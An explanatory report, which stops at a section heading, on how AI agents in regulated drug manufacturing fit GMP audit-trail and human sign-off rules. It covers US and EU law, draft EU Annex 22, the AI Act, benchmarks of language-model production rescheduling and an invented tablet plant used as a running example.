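# Audit trails and human sign-off for AI agents on the regulated shop floor

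## How a regulated shop floor works and what an AI agent can do there

Makers of medicines must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in US texts, where the C stands for "current"), the legally required rules for making medicines consistently to their specification. The rules require a manufacturer to be able to show who changed what on the shop floor, when and why, and that an authorised person is responsible for the change. Most of that proof comes from audit trails and signatures. An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record from which an inspector can reconstruct how data were created, changed or deleted. A signature, on paper or electronic, ties a decision to a named person. Both were developed for human operators and machines that follow fixed rules. Neither suits an AI agent well, meaning a system built on a trained model that chooses actions and carries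 them out through other software. Such an agent can reschedule a production line or correct a drying temperature overnight with nobody at the screen.

The rules rely so heavily on records because testing the finished product proves rather little. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing destroys the tablets, so nobody can test them all. If 1% of the batch (20,000 tablets) is defective, the probability that a random sample of 100 contains no defective tablets is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If 0.1% (2,000 tablets) is defective, the probability is about 90%. Patients can't see, smell or taste the difference either. Confidence in the other 1,999,900 tablets therefore has to come from sound equipment, trained people, a reliable process, and a record showing that the batch went through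 that process as planned.

The law treats the manufacturing process as part of the product. In the US, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its manufacturer does not comply with current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). FDA notes that the word does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the drug itself, so a manufacturer can be in violation even if its tablets are good.

The usual standard for trustworthy records is ALCOA+. It requires data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous (written down when the thing happened), original and accurate; the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. An agent most obviously complicates attribution, because every entry has to be traceable to whoever made it, and a model cannot be held accountable for an entry as an operator can.

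### One tablet batch from order to release

A batch starts as a production order for a product, a quantity and a date. The manufacturer keeps an approved master record for each product that lists the materials, steps, equipment and limits. The plant issues a batch record from the master record, and this becomes the complete account of who made and checked that batch and how.

Operators weigh out the active ingredient and the other powders. A granulator binds the powders into granules, a dryer removes the water, and a press compresses the granules into tablets. During compression, an operator or an automatic balance periodically weighs a sample of tablets because, if the blend is uniform, a tablet's weight determines its dose. Coating and packaging follow. At each step, a person or machine enters values, times and identities into the batch record, while the laboratory tests its samples.

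A deviation is any departure from an approved procedure or limit, such as a press stopping mid-run or a weight drifting out of range. Staff must record every deviation and investigate the significant ones. If they find a cause they can remove, they open a CAPA (corrective and preventive action), the formal process for removing the cause and checking that the remedy worked. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) lists the people this takes: a quality manager, a subject matter expert, an owner for the CAPA and an approver. They produce a deviation record, an investigation report, a CAPA plan and later an effectiveness review. The person who investigates is not allowed to approve the resulting CAPA. The same paper cites industry estimates that poor quality costs drug makers 25–40% of operating expenses, against 4–8% in semiconductors. Those estimates date from 2004 and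 2021 and are surely rough, but they help explain why companies apply AI to this part of the work.

The evidence for a single deviation is usually spread across several places. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives a made-up example from a sterile filling line. At 03:14 a monitoring agent flags that the pressure difference in an isolator (a sealed, clean enclosure) fell to 8.2 millibar for six minutes, below the minimum of 10.0. The pressure curve is in the historian, a database of sensor readings. The deviation record is in the quality management software, the shift leader's note is on a daily management board, and the batch record is split between the business system and a printed file. Anyone investigating the event has to combine these four sources by hand.

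Production cannot release its own work. In the US, a quality unit makes that decision independently of production. *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)*, as reprinted by Part 11 Solutions, gives the unit authority to approve or reject materials, packaging, labels and drug products, and to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated. In the EU, a named Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch before release. An open deviation can block release in either system, so a few minutes of trouble on one machine can keep a whole batch in the warehouse until the investigation ends.

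### The software layers

Modern plants run most of this through software, which engineers usually picture as a stack.

| Layer | What it does | What an agent could change there |
|---|---|---|
| Business planning | Holds orders, stock and due dates | The quantity or date of an order |
| Manufacturing execution system (MES) | Issues production steps to operators and machines and builds the electronic batch record | The sequence of batches, the machine for a batch, the status of a batch |
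| Process control | Keeps temperatures, speeds and pressures at their set points and logs the readings | A set point |
| Equipment | Presses, dryers and sensors, with their own controllers | The start or stop of a machine function |

Scheduling software usually sits between the first two rows. An agent sits outside the stack and can access whichever layers its owners have connected it to. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), which covers manufacturing in general, describes agents connected to the MES, scheduling software, process control and equipment. After a rush order or a breakdown, some agents work out a new plan and send it to the MES to carry out. Others adjust process parameters, such as welding current, moulding temperature and cutting settings, in a closed loop. In drug manufacture, adjusting process parameters directly affects the product.

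An agent can control machines. In the experimental factory described in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each module has its own language-model agent and a small server that offers the module's skills as commands the agent can call. These commands travel over OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard, and move the hardware.

### What makes a system an agent

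A dryer illustrates the difference between fixed-rule automation, an advisory model and an agent. Plants have relied on fixed-rule automation for decades. An ordinary control loop adds heat when the air falls below 60 °C and cuts it when the air gets too hot. An engineer wrote that rule, and the same reading always produces the same response. An advisory model might predict from the sensor data that the granules will be too wet in ten minutes and show a warning to the operator, who decides what to do and makes any change. An agent would read the same trend, choose a new set point of 63 °C and write it into the control system.

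This definition depends more on whether a system can act than on what kind of model it uses, and whether it can act depends largely on the access people give it. *APEX* (2026), a framework for agent-assisted production scheduling, points out that an agent need not use a large language model. Some systems coordinate conventional solvers, and others use a policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Conversely, a language model that searches old reports and drafts a summary is advisory as long as it cannot write to anything that matters.

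### What manufacturers use in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of AI use in life sciences give widely different results, mostly because their questions differ. Indian Pharma Post's *Life sciences firms move from AI pilots to scaled adoption* reports that nearly 87% of life-science respondents to a survey by the consultancy KPMG are integrating AI agents into "workflows, products, and services". That covers the whole company, from marketing to research. CRB, a firm that designs and builds drug factories, asked more than 400 research and manufacturing professionals about clinical and commercial manufacturing. According to BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing*, 1% use AI in most or all applications there, 8% are scaling it for many and 17% for a few. The other 74% have not got that far, though most of them are planning or considering it. CRB's survey is the relevant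 one for the shop floor, but it counts AI of every kind, so the share that lets an agent act must be smaller.

Nearly half of CRB's respondents named accuracy or quality as a major concern. Insufficient validation standards came next (validation is documented evidence that a system does what it should), followed by unclear accountability and lack of transparency. Pharma Manufacturing, citing a GlobalData report, describes AI as still an emerging capability in drug manufacture, with many companies in pilot programmes. The exception it names is Eli Lilly, where digital twins (computer models that mirror a real process) have reached production scale.

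European regulators see a comparable mix. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the AI uses that companies have raised with the agency. In manufacturing, these include process models and digital twins, automated visual inspection, robots for sterile areas, and prediction of maintenance needs and shelf life. No entry describes an agent that reschedules production, although one entry, AI that supports "manufacturing and supply processes or activities", is broad enough to cover it. The agency does not claim that the list is complete, but if rescheduling agents were common in European plants, the report would probably name them.

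Scheduling is moving beyond spreadsheets, but with more conventional software than language models. *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a site that makes tablets and other solid medicines for a global company. Its planners started with spreadsheets and physical boards, then moved to a commercial scheduling platform. The site is now developing a constraint solver, a program that searches for timetables satisfying every stated rule, with work calendars and cleaning times taken from plant data. One stated aim is to let operations, planning and quality staff all audit the model. The solver works from a fixed snapshot of orders and resources and does not use a language model.

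Language models have advanced furthest in deviation handling, where they act as advisers. *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (Health Data Management, November 2026) describes one such tool at FUJIFILM Biotechnologies, which makes medicines under contract for other companies. Its chief digital and information officer, Mike Tomasco, said that the software helps staff write more consistent reports, searches roughly two decades of records and suggests root causes. People check the evidence and close the case. This is the company's own account, and Tomasco gave no figures for time saved or for how often the suggestions are wrong. He also distinguished this tool from the mathematical models that have long helped staff follow a process as it runs. The two need different tests, because a process model's predictions can be compared with actual production results, whereas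 an investigation assistant may suggest a plausible cause that nobody ever confirms.

Some claims about AI on the shop floor come from vendors. In European Pharmaceutical Review, Adam Cross of the software company Octave writes that AI-assisted predictive maintenance is "already widely deployed". He cites a survey with the research firm Forrester in which 65% of manufacturers planned to invest in it within a year, but those plans don't show that it is already in use. Tech.eu's *Playbook raises €8M to help pharma companies keep AI agents compliant* (2026) describes a Munich start-up that converts written procedures into structured data. Playbook says a large drug maker typically keeps between 5,000 and 8,000 procedural documents, and its chief executive adds that some contradict each other. The figure helps Playbook sell its product, but the problem seems real. Experienced staff know which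 procedure applies when a sensor fails at night, and an agent that acts in their place must find the current version of that procedure.

Batch review, in which quality staff read through a finished record before release, is a natural use for a language model, but EMA's list does not include it. The most concrete public case of AI near the batch record is one that led to an FDA warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026. According to BioSpace, the company had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and master production records. The AI wrote documents and did not run equipment.

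### Tests of language models on rescheduling

Almost all public tests of rescheduling agents have been run in simulations or laboratory set-ups. Most are based on the job-shop problem, in which each job consists of several operations in a fixed order, each operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and each machine can do only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. In the dynamic version, machines break down, jobs arrive or vanish, and processing times change, so the agent must revise the schedule while work is under way.

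Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DScheLLM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 examples of such repairs and tested it on disrupted versions of a classic problem with six jobs and six machines, using 30 cases per scenario. After a single disruption, the model wrote the new schedule directly. Of the 30 schedules, 22 (73.33%) were feasible, and 14 of those were also optimal. The other eight broke a constraint, for instance by putting two jobs on one machine at the same time. With so few cases, the true feasibility rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%, and even 86% is too low for a plant to send the output straight to its MES.

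For several disruptions at once, Zhang and colleagues changed the division of labour so that the model only restated the new situation in a standard format and a conventional solver computed the schedule. The solver could read every restatement, but it would also accept a well-formed description of the wrong situation and compute a valid schedule for conditions that didn't exist in the plant. When the model could choose the method, it used the slower solver route in only a third of the complex cases and answered directly in the rest. A plant would do better to leave that choice to a fixed check outside the model.

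*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tests how well language models schedule production when the surrounding software rules out illegal moves. Ten models chose each next step in 70 simulated cases with breakdowns, maintenance and changing due dates. Total production time was on average between 1.01% and 1.93% longer, depending on the model, than in the best schedule that any method had found for the same case. The paper also tested 24 fixed dispatching rules, which combine a simple recipe such as "take the shortest operation first" with a rule for picking the machine. Production time was 1.11% longer than in the best schedule with the best fixed rule, 1.94% with the median rule and 51.52% with the worst.

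So the language models avoided disastrous results, but none clearly beat a good one-line rule. The top model's lead of a tenth of a percentage point is well within the noise. Most of the ten were small or low-cost versions from 2025, and larger and newer models may do better. Cao and colleagues also report an "Observability Paradox", in which a model with full structural information about the problem did worse (1.66% behind the best) than one with a short statistical summary (0.65%). This result calls for some caution because the standard error on the first figure is about one percentage point, as large as the difference itself, and the medians are much closer, at 0.35% and 0.25%. Still, it doesn't support the idea that connecting an agent to every data source will improve its decisions.

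Another approach is to have the language model write the scheduling rules instead of making the decisions. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026), the model analyzes logs from a simulated factory with transport vehicles and proposes rules, which the simulator then scores. Each line has a fault every 80 to 120 minutes, and repairs take 20 to 60 minutes. Conventional methods had total scores in the low 60s, while the new framework's best run scored 78.61. In a later comparison, the best rule beat every representative conventional method in all 100 matched simulations. The size of the gain may not carry over, because the study used one simulated factory and the winning rule was chosen from several runs. It matters more to a regulated plant that engineers can read, test and freeze a finished rule before it is used in production, which they cannot do with a decision that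 a model makes on the spot during a night shift.

Hardware faults add another difficulty, because an agent first has to work out what has happened. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* compares three arrangements: a central orchestrator, agents that talk to each other as peers, and a single agent in charge of everything. The comparison uses nine production challenges, some involving silent defects, where a part fails without raising an alarm. The single agent solved 93%, but 88% without a live feed of the factory's state, because it had trouble telling real defects from its own mistaken picture of the machines. With several agents, the diagnosis of a fault became diluted as it passed from one to the next. The paper also discusses a more cautious alternative, in which agents write production programs that a simulator checks and a human engineer approves before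 anything runs.

None of these tests involved medicines. Zhang and colleagues gave their model constraints on job order, machine assignment, overlap and maintenance. They did not include cleaning between products, which the real tablet site models carefully, or any limit on how long half-finished material may wait.

### The invented plant

The plant in this example and its numbers are invented. It makes tablets for the US and the EU, so its batches need both a quality unit and a QP. It has an MES with electronic batch records, several tablet presses, and a dryer through which granules flow continuously. An AI agent monitors the whole floor.

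At 02:10 one of the presses fails. Batch A was due to run on it. Two other things also need attention that night, and within a minute the agent has three proposals:

1. Move batch A to another press, where it will run 14 hours later than planned.
2. Raise the inlet air of the dryer from 60 to 63 °C, because the moisture of the granules in batch B is rising. The approved range is 55 to 65 °C.
3. Put batch C on hold, because a sample of its tablets has failed a weight check.

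In the invented plant, the first proposal goes through the scheduling software to the MES. It raises the question of how long granules may stand, so it is not purely a matter of logistics. The second goes to process control and changes process conditions while the plant is making a medicine. The third changes the status of a batch in the MES, which stops anyone from processing it further. As first installed, the agent has write access to all of these systems and could make all three changes before anyone had read the alarm. The plant has to build in a step if it wants the agent to wait for a person.

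## Which rules apply and which are still drafts

The invented plant's agent can write to the MES and to the dryer controls. Whether the plant may let it do so depends on legal texts that mostly predate such agents. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) points out that neither the US GMP regulations nor the EU's GMP guide specifically addresses AI, although both are flexible enough to accommodate it. The law firm adds that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition". But manufacturers that use AI aren't exempt from enforcement. FDA had no GMP rule on AI when it sent Purolea its warning letter in April 2026.

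### Law, guidance and industry guides

A law binds the plant directly. Official guidance explains how a regulator reads the law, and a plant may use another method if it can show that the method meets the legal requirement. Guidance still carries weight in practice, because an inspector who finds that a plant has ignored it will ask what the plant does instead, and the plant needs a documented answer. An industry guide, such as GAMP 5 from the engineering society ISPE, is advice from practitioners and has no legal force of its own. Readers can usually tell laws from guidance by their verbs, since laws use "shall" or "must" and guidance uses "should".

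Companies must also follow rules they write themselves. Under 21 CFR 211.100, US drug makers must follow their own written production procedures and record and justify any deviation. If a plant copies a paragraph from GAMP 5 into a procedure, an inspector can hold the plant to that paragraph. The plant is also bound by the product's marketing authorisation, because it describes the manufacturing process that the regulator approved. If the authorisation for the invented tablet gives a drying range of 55 to 65 °C, internal approval does not allow the agent to go to 66 °C.

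The easiest way to work out which rules apply is to start with the product and the countries where the company sells it, because these determine which GMP law the plant is under. The plant then lists the relevant texts and checks whether each one is law or guidance, whether it is final, and whether its date of application has passed. It needs to consider the AI agent only after that, to see whether the agent brings in other laws, such as those on machine safety or the management of workers.

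### US medicines

The duty to follow current good manufacturing practice comes from the adulteration rule in section 501 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since 2012, the section has defined this practice to include "oversight and controls over the manufacture of drugs to ensure quality". That wording covers an agent that sets a dryer temperature, just as it covers a thermostat, because it applies to how the company makes the drug, whatever technology it uses.

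21 CFR Part 210 contains the general GMP provisions and definitions, and Part 211 contains the requirements for finished medicines. Section 211.68 is the most awkward for an agent because it requires controls over computer systems so that only "authorized personnel" change master production records and other records. The drafters plainly had people in mind. A plant could argue that an agent satisfies the rule if it works inside limits that authorised people have approved, but FDA has not published a GMP rule that confirms this reading. An agent that changes a record on its own initiative, with no authorised person responsible for the change, would be much harder to defend.

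21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper and ink. It has applied since August 1997 and requires audit trails. Separate regulations, such as Part 211 for medicines, specify which records a plant must keep. FDA calls these predicate rules.

FDA does not enforce all of Part 11. In its 2003 guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the agency said it would interpret the scope narrowly and would normally not enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying. It continued to enforce the requirements on access limits, authority checks, training and electronic signatures. A plant must still meet the predicate rules, so the policy does not make audit trails optional in the US. If a plant cannot show who changed a batch record and when, it has a problem under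 Part 211 even if FDA takes no action under Part 11.

FDA has published little about using AI to run a plant. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug makers, lists FDA guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions and FRAME, an FDA initiative on advanced manufacturing that names AI as a priority. Arnold & Porter's notice of March 2026 still describes the guidance as a draft. The guidance deals with the credibility of information that a company produces with AI and gives to the regulator, and it does not set conditions for an agent that reschedules a press.

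### EU medicines

EU law on human medicines consists mostly of directives, which each member state must turn into national law. Directive 2001/83/EC requires manufacturers to follow GMP and requires a QP to certify each batch. Directive (EU) 2017/1572 contains the GMP principles. For electronic data, it requires the manufacturer to validate the system, protect the data against loss or damage, and maintain audit trails. Audit trails are therefore a legal duty in the EU, though the directive doesn't specify what they must contain.

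The specification is in EudraLex Volume 4, the EU's GMP guide, which inspectors use to interpret the directives. Chapter 4 covers documentation and Annex 11 covers computerised systems. The version of Annex 11 that took effect on 30 June 2011 is still current. It is about five pages long and does not mention machine learning.

The EU published a large reform of its medicines law on 3 December 2026, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) gives 23 December as the date of entry into force. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) explains that a new directive replaces Directive 2001/83/EC and that member states must again transpose it. Most of the new rules apply only 24 months after entry into force, in December 2028, and Arthur Cox's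 *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the existing rules continue until then. Even after that, the direct effect on the shop floor may be small. GMP Compliance's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* finds that the legislation "does not explicitly address GMP or quality-system expectations", although manufacturers will probably have to update some of their processes.

A plant that sells in both the EU and the US has to satisfy both sets of rules, but it might not be inspected twice as often, because the EU and the US recognise each other's GMP inspections. Since 1 October 2025, this recognition has also covered FDA inspections in third countries, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). An EU batch still needs its QP even when the inspection is shared.

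### The drafts of July 2025

In July 2025 the European Commission published three drafts for consultation: a revised Chapter 4, a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. EMA's inspectors wrote them with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates from many countries, so the final texts will probably matter well outside the EU. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) dates publication to 7 July, while EMA's annual report gives 10 July. Both give 7 October 2025 as the consultation's closing date.

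The draft Annex 11 is 19 pages long, nearly four times the length of the version in force. NSF lists 17 headings in it, including identity and access management, audit trails, electronic signatures, alarms and security. The draft Chapter 4 adds data governance and a part on signatures. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, this draft would require documents to stay complete and readable throughout their life, whether they are text, images, video or audio. That could matter for an agent that works from camera pictures.

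Annex 22 would be the first part of the guide to deal specifically with AI. It covers a model's intended use, training and test data, performance measures, change control, monitoring and human review. As drafted, it excludes generative models, including large language models, from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would supplement Annex 11, so a plant with an AI model would have to meet both.

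None of the three drafts is final, and they have moved at different speeds. According to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, an EMA official told an industry conference in April 2026 that the inspectors had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22. They had sorted around 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had yet to review them in detail, and they expected to finish over the summer.

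The target date for Annex 22 has already slipped once. In February 2026, EMA expected a final document by the end of the year, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, which also reports about 1,300 comments on the draft. By June, the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of its data steering group. The annex was still a consultation draft when Pharmaceutical Online published its article on 4 November 2026. Scilife, a vendor of quality software, says no one has announced an implementation period or an effective date.

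Early 2027 looks optimistic because a central part of the draft is in dispute. Many respondents did not want the guide to prohibit a whole technology. At a meeting in February 2026, industry asked to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework", according to notes published by EMA (2026). EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), shows that the agency was still undecided. EMA asked experts how Annex 22 could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". If the inspectors rewrite the exclusion, they will also need to write the conditions that replace it. They could start from the 2025 draft's provision for noncritical work, which makes qualified people responsible for checking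 that a generative model's outputs suit the intended use, but critical applications may well need more.

A plant should therefore treat the three drafts differently when it plans. Inspectors already ask about the subjects in the new Annex 11, and these are likely to stay in the final version in some form, so a company takes little risk by designing its records to the draft. It takes a much larger risk if it buys a language-model agent for critical decisions in the hope that the final Annex 22 will allow it.

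In January 2026 EMA and FDA also jointly published ten non-binding principles of good AI practice for medicines, covering everything from research through manufacture to safety monitoring. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* lists them. They include human-centred design, a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, documented data and management of the model throughout its life. The principles are too general for a plant to determine from them whether an agent may change a set point, but they show that the two agencies agree on the direction. EMA's June minutes mention a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, due in late 2026. It may be more useful in daily work than the principles, because American and European staff often use the same word for different things.

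### Veterinary medicines

Regulation (EU) 2025/2091 has applied to all makers of veterinary medicines since 16 July 2026, with no transition by company size or product type. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly and needs no national law. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that requirements that used to be guidance, worded with "should", are now law, worded with "shall". The regulation's six annexes cover computerised systems and data integrity, among other things. GMP Publishing reports that the EU has since dropped the two annexes on veterinary products from the GMP guide.

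The legal force of the audit trail requirements has probably changed more than their content. Under Annex 11 of 2011, manufacturers should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in a record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. According to the Mondaq briefing, the objective of the new regulation is still alignment with existing GMP principles. GMP Publishing cites the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, which considers the underlying requirements largely unchanged. A veterinary plant should still check its systems against the exact wording of the new annex, because a missing audit trail there can now be a breach of law rather than a departure from guidance.

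The change also means that veterinary companies can't be sure how much weight Annex 22 will have in their plants until EMA clarifies this. The annex will join a guide that no longer governs veterinary manufacture, but EMA's steering group agreed in June 2026 that AI guidance should cover human and veterinary medicines by default. The group also agreed that a future roadmap should state which of the two each document covers.

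### Medical devices, food and aerospace

Other regulated industries also want records and a responsible person, but they place the sign-off at different points.

US makers of medical devices have worked under a new quality system rule since 2 February 2026. FDA rewrote 21 CFR Part 820 to incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers, which had been voluntary in the US and is now law. The standard requires companies to validate software they use in production, keep changes to records identifiable, and record who authorised the release of a product. A named person has to release the device, even if an agent does much of the other work on the shop floor.

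In food manufacturing, the review can come later. Under 21 CFR Part 117, which covers most human food in the US, a company must document every corrective action, for example after an oven fails to reach the temperature that kills bacteria. The company must create records as the activity happens, and they must carry the signature or initials of the person who performed it. A specially qualified individual reviews the monitoring and corrective-action records, or oversees their review, normally within seven working days. When an agent performed the activity, the requirement for initials has the same weakness as "authorized personnel" in the drug rules. Part 117 exempts its electronic records from Part 11, so a food plant with the same MES as a drug plant has fewer formal duties for it.

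Aerospace relies on traceability and on certificates for finished parts. The US regulation, 14 CFR Part 21, requires approved manufacturers to keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical components. Authorised individuals sign the release documents that accompany parts. Much of the detail comes from AS9100, an industry standard that aircraft makers impose on their suppliers by contract. A supplier that ignores the standard may lose the customer but does not break aviation law. AS9100 requires suppliers to validate software that controls a production process before using it.

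### When the EU AI Act applies to a factory agent

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging and human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Working in a drug plant will not by itself make most factory agents high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in the Act and needs an independent conformity assessment. Medicines law is not on the list, so an agent that spoils a batch by drying it badly may harm patients and break GMP law without coming under the high-risk rules. An agent that controls the dryer's explosion protection could be high-risk, because a failure there could injure people nearby.

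Scheduling can also bring an agent under the Act. The list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. When the agent in the invented plant moves batch A to another press, it allocates work to a machine, which is not on the list. If it also picked the operator with the fewest past errors, it would be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. Choosing whoever is on shift and trained for that press is probably outside the category, but an agent that learns from past shifts could start choosing operators by their past behaviour without anyone intending it. A plant can avoid this problem by giving the agent no personal performance data.

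Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The company that uses the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Under GMP, EU manufacturers must keep batch documentation much longer, for at least five years after the QP certifies the batch or one year after the batch expires, whichever is longer. The GMP period also applies to any log that is part of the batch record.

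Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so it is less strict than batch release, where the quality unit or the QP must make a decision before a batch leaves the plant.

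These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The effect of the Omnibus on medicines law is still unclear, and EMA's steering group asked the Commission in June to analyse it.

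### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its logging duties fall on the machine's builder and concern the safety of people near the machine, not tablet quality. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its safety-relevant software, legitimate or not. The builder must also make it possible to keep a log of interventions and new safety software versions for five years after each upload. In machines with self-evolving behaviour, software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for one year. Authorities can ask for these records to check conformity.

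The regulation can also apply to existing machines. A company that substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protective measures. Adding an agent that only sends a press new production orders should not count, but adding one that can restart the press while someone is clearing a jam might.

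Under the AI Act as first adopted, machinery law was one of the product laws that could make a safety component high-risk, so a self-learning safety component would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and machinery law. The May 2026 compromise on the Omnibus was to take machinery out of the AI Act's direct application and let the Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. A company ordering a machine with such a component should have the supplier confirm, against the published text, which requirements it built the machine to meet.

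### Status of each rule at the end of 2026

| Rule | Legal force | Date | Main duty for a plant with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug statute, section 501 | Law | In force | Make medicines under CGMP, or they count as adulterated |
| 21 CFR 210 and 211 | Law | In force | Let only authorised personnel change records; justify deviations |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Law, partly unenforced since 2003 | In force since 1997 | Keep electronic records and signatures trustworthy |
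| Directives 2001/83/EC and (EU) 2017/1572 | Law, through national rules | In force; most of the reform applies from December 2028 | Follow GMP, maintain audit trails, have a QP certify each batch |
| EudraLex Volume 4, Annex 11 of 2011 | Official guidance | In effect since June 2011 | Control and validate computerised systems |
| Draft Chapter 4 and draft Annex 11 | None yet | No final date | Govern data; meet more detailed rules on access, trails and signatures |
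| Draft Annex 22 | None yet | Expected in early 2027 | Define, test and monitor AI models |
| Regulation (EU) 2025/2091 (veterinary) | Directly binding law | 16 July 2026 | Meet GMP, including rules on computerised systems |
| FDA–EMA principles | Non-binding | January 2026 | Use AI in a documented, risk-based way |
| 21 CFR Part 820 (devices) | Law | 2 February 2026 | Validate production software; record who releases the product |
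| 21 CFR Part 117 (food) | Law | In force | Document corrective actions and review the records |
| 14 CFR Part 21 (aerospace) | Law | In force | Keep quality records for five or ten years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Directly binding law | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Log events; let people oversee and stop the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Directly binding law | 20 January 2027 | Builder enables logs of safety software and its decisions |

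The invented plant makes tablets for human use in the US and the EU, so the first five rows of the table apply to it now, although Annex 11 applies only as guidance. The veterinary, device, food and aerospace rules do not apply. The AI Act's high-risk duties would become relevant only if the plant gave the agent a safety function or let it choose operators based on their behaviour. The Machinery Regulation will cover any new press the plant buys after 20 January 2027, but it will cover the press that failed at 02:10 only if someone substantially modifies it.

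## Sorting the agent's actions by their effect on the product

The invented plant can't decide how to log or approve its agent's three proposals until it knows what each one would do to the tablets. The command alone gives little indication of this. Postponing batch A and postponing a delivery of cartons are both one-line changes in scheduling software, but batch A consists of granules that age while they wait. Because no one will hold a risk assessment at 02:10, the plant has to sort actions by their consequences in advance.

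### Quality risk management

The usual method comes from Q9, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug makers agree on technical standards. The current version, EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), took effect in the EU on 26 July 2023. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some risk assessment tools also consider detectability, the ability to discover a hazard. For the dryer, severity is how much badly dried granules could harm a patient, probability is how often the agent would choose a bad temperature, and detectability depends on whether a moisture test would catch the error before compression.

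Many companies score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which can rank a minor problem above a serious one. Suppose the invented plant gives "agent sends the wrong tablet strength to packaging" a 5 for severity, a 1 for probability and a 2 for detectability (a low score means that staff would easily notice), for a total of 10. "Agent dries the granules slightly too slowly" gets 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 12, so it ranks above a possible overdose. The plant can avoid this by treating any action with the highest severity score strictly, whatever its total.

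According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity in Quality*, the 2023 revision focused on four topics: subjectivity, product availability, formality and risk-based decisions. Subjectivity arises when people perceive hazards differently, scoring scales are poor, or the risk question is vague. Staff can use MES data to answer a specific question such as "Could moving a batch to another press take its granules past their validated hold time?", but "Could the agent harm a batch?" is too vague.

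Formality is the amount of structure and documentation in an assessment. Under EMA's text, it varies along a continuum, rising with uncertainty, importance and complexity, and a shortage of resources does not justify reducing it. An agent new to a plant involves high uncertainty, so the first sorting of its actions calls for a team from several departments and a written report.

The guideline allows later decisions to be rule-based, with no new risk assessment, when existing procedures or limits already determine the outcome. This suits an agent well because people assess the risk once and set the limits, and software then checks every action against them. The rules cover only the situations the team considered, so if the team never considered two presses failing on the same night, the agent has no approved rule for it. A plant also cannot use a risk assessment to justify a practice that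 regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable.

### Five tests in order

The tests below start with the limits that the plant has the least freedom to change.

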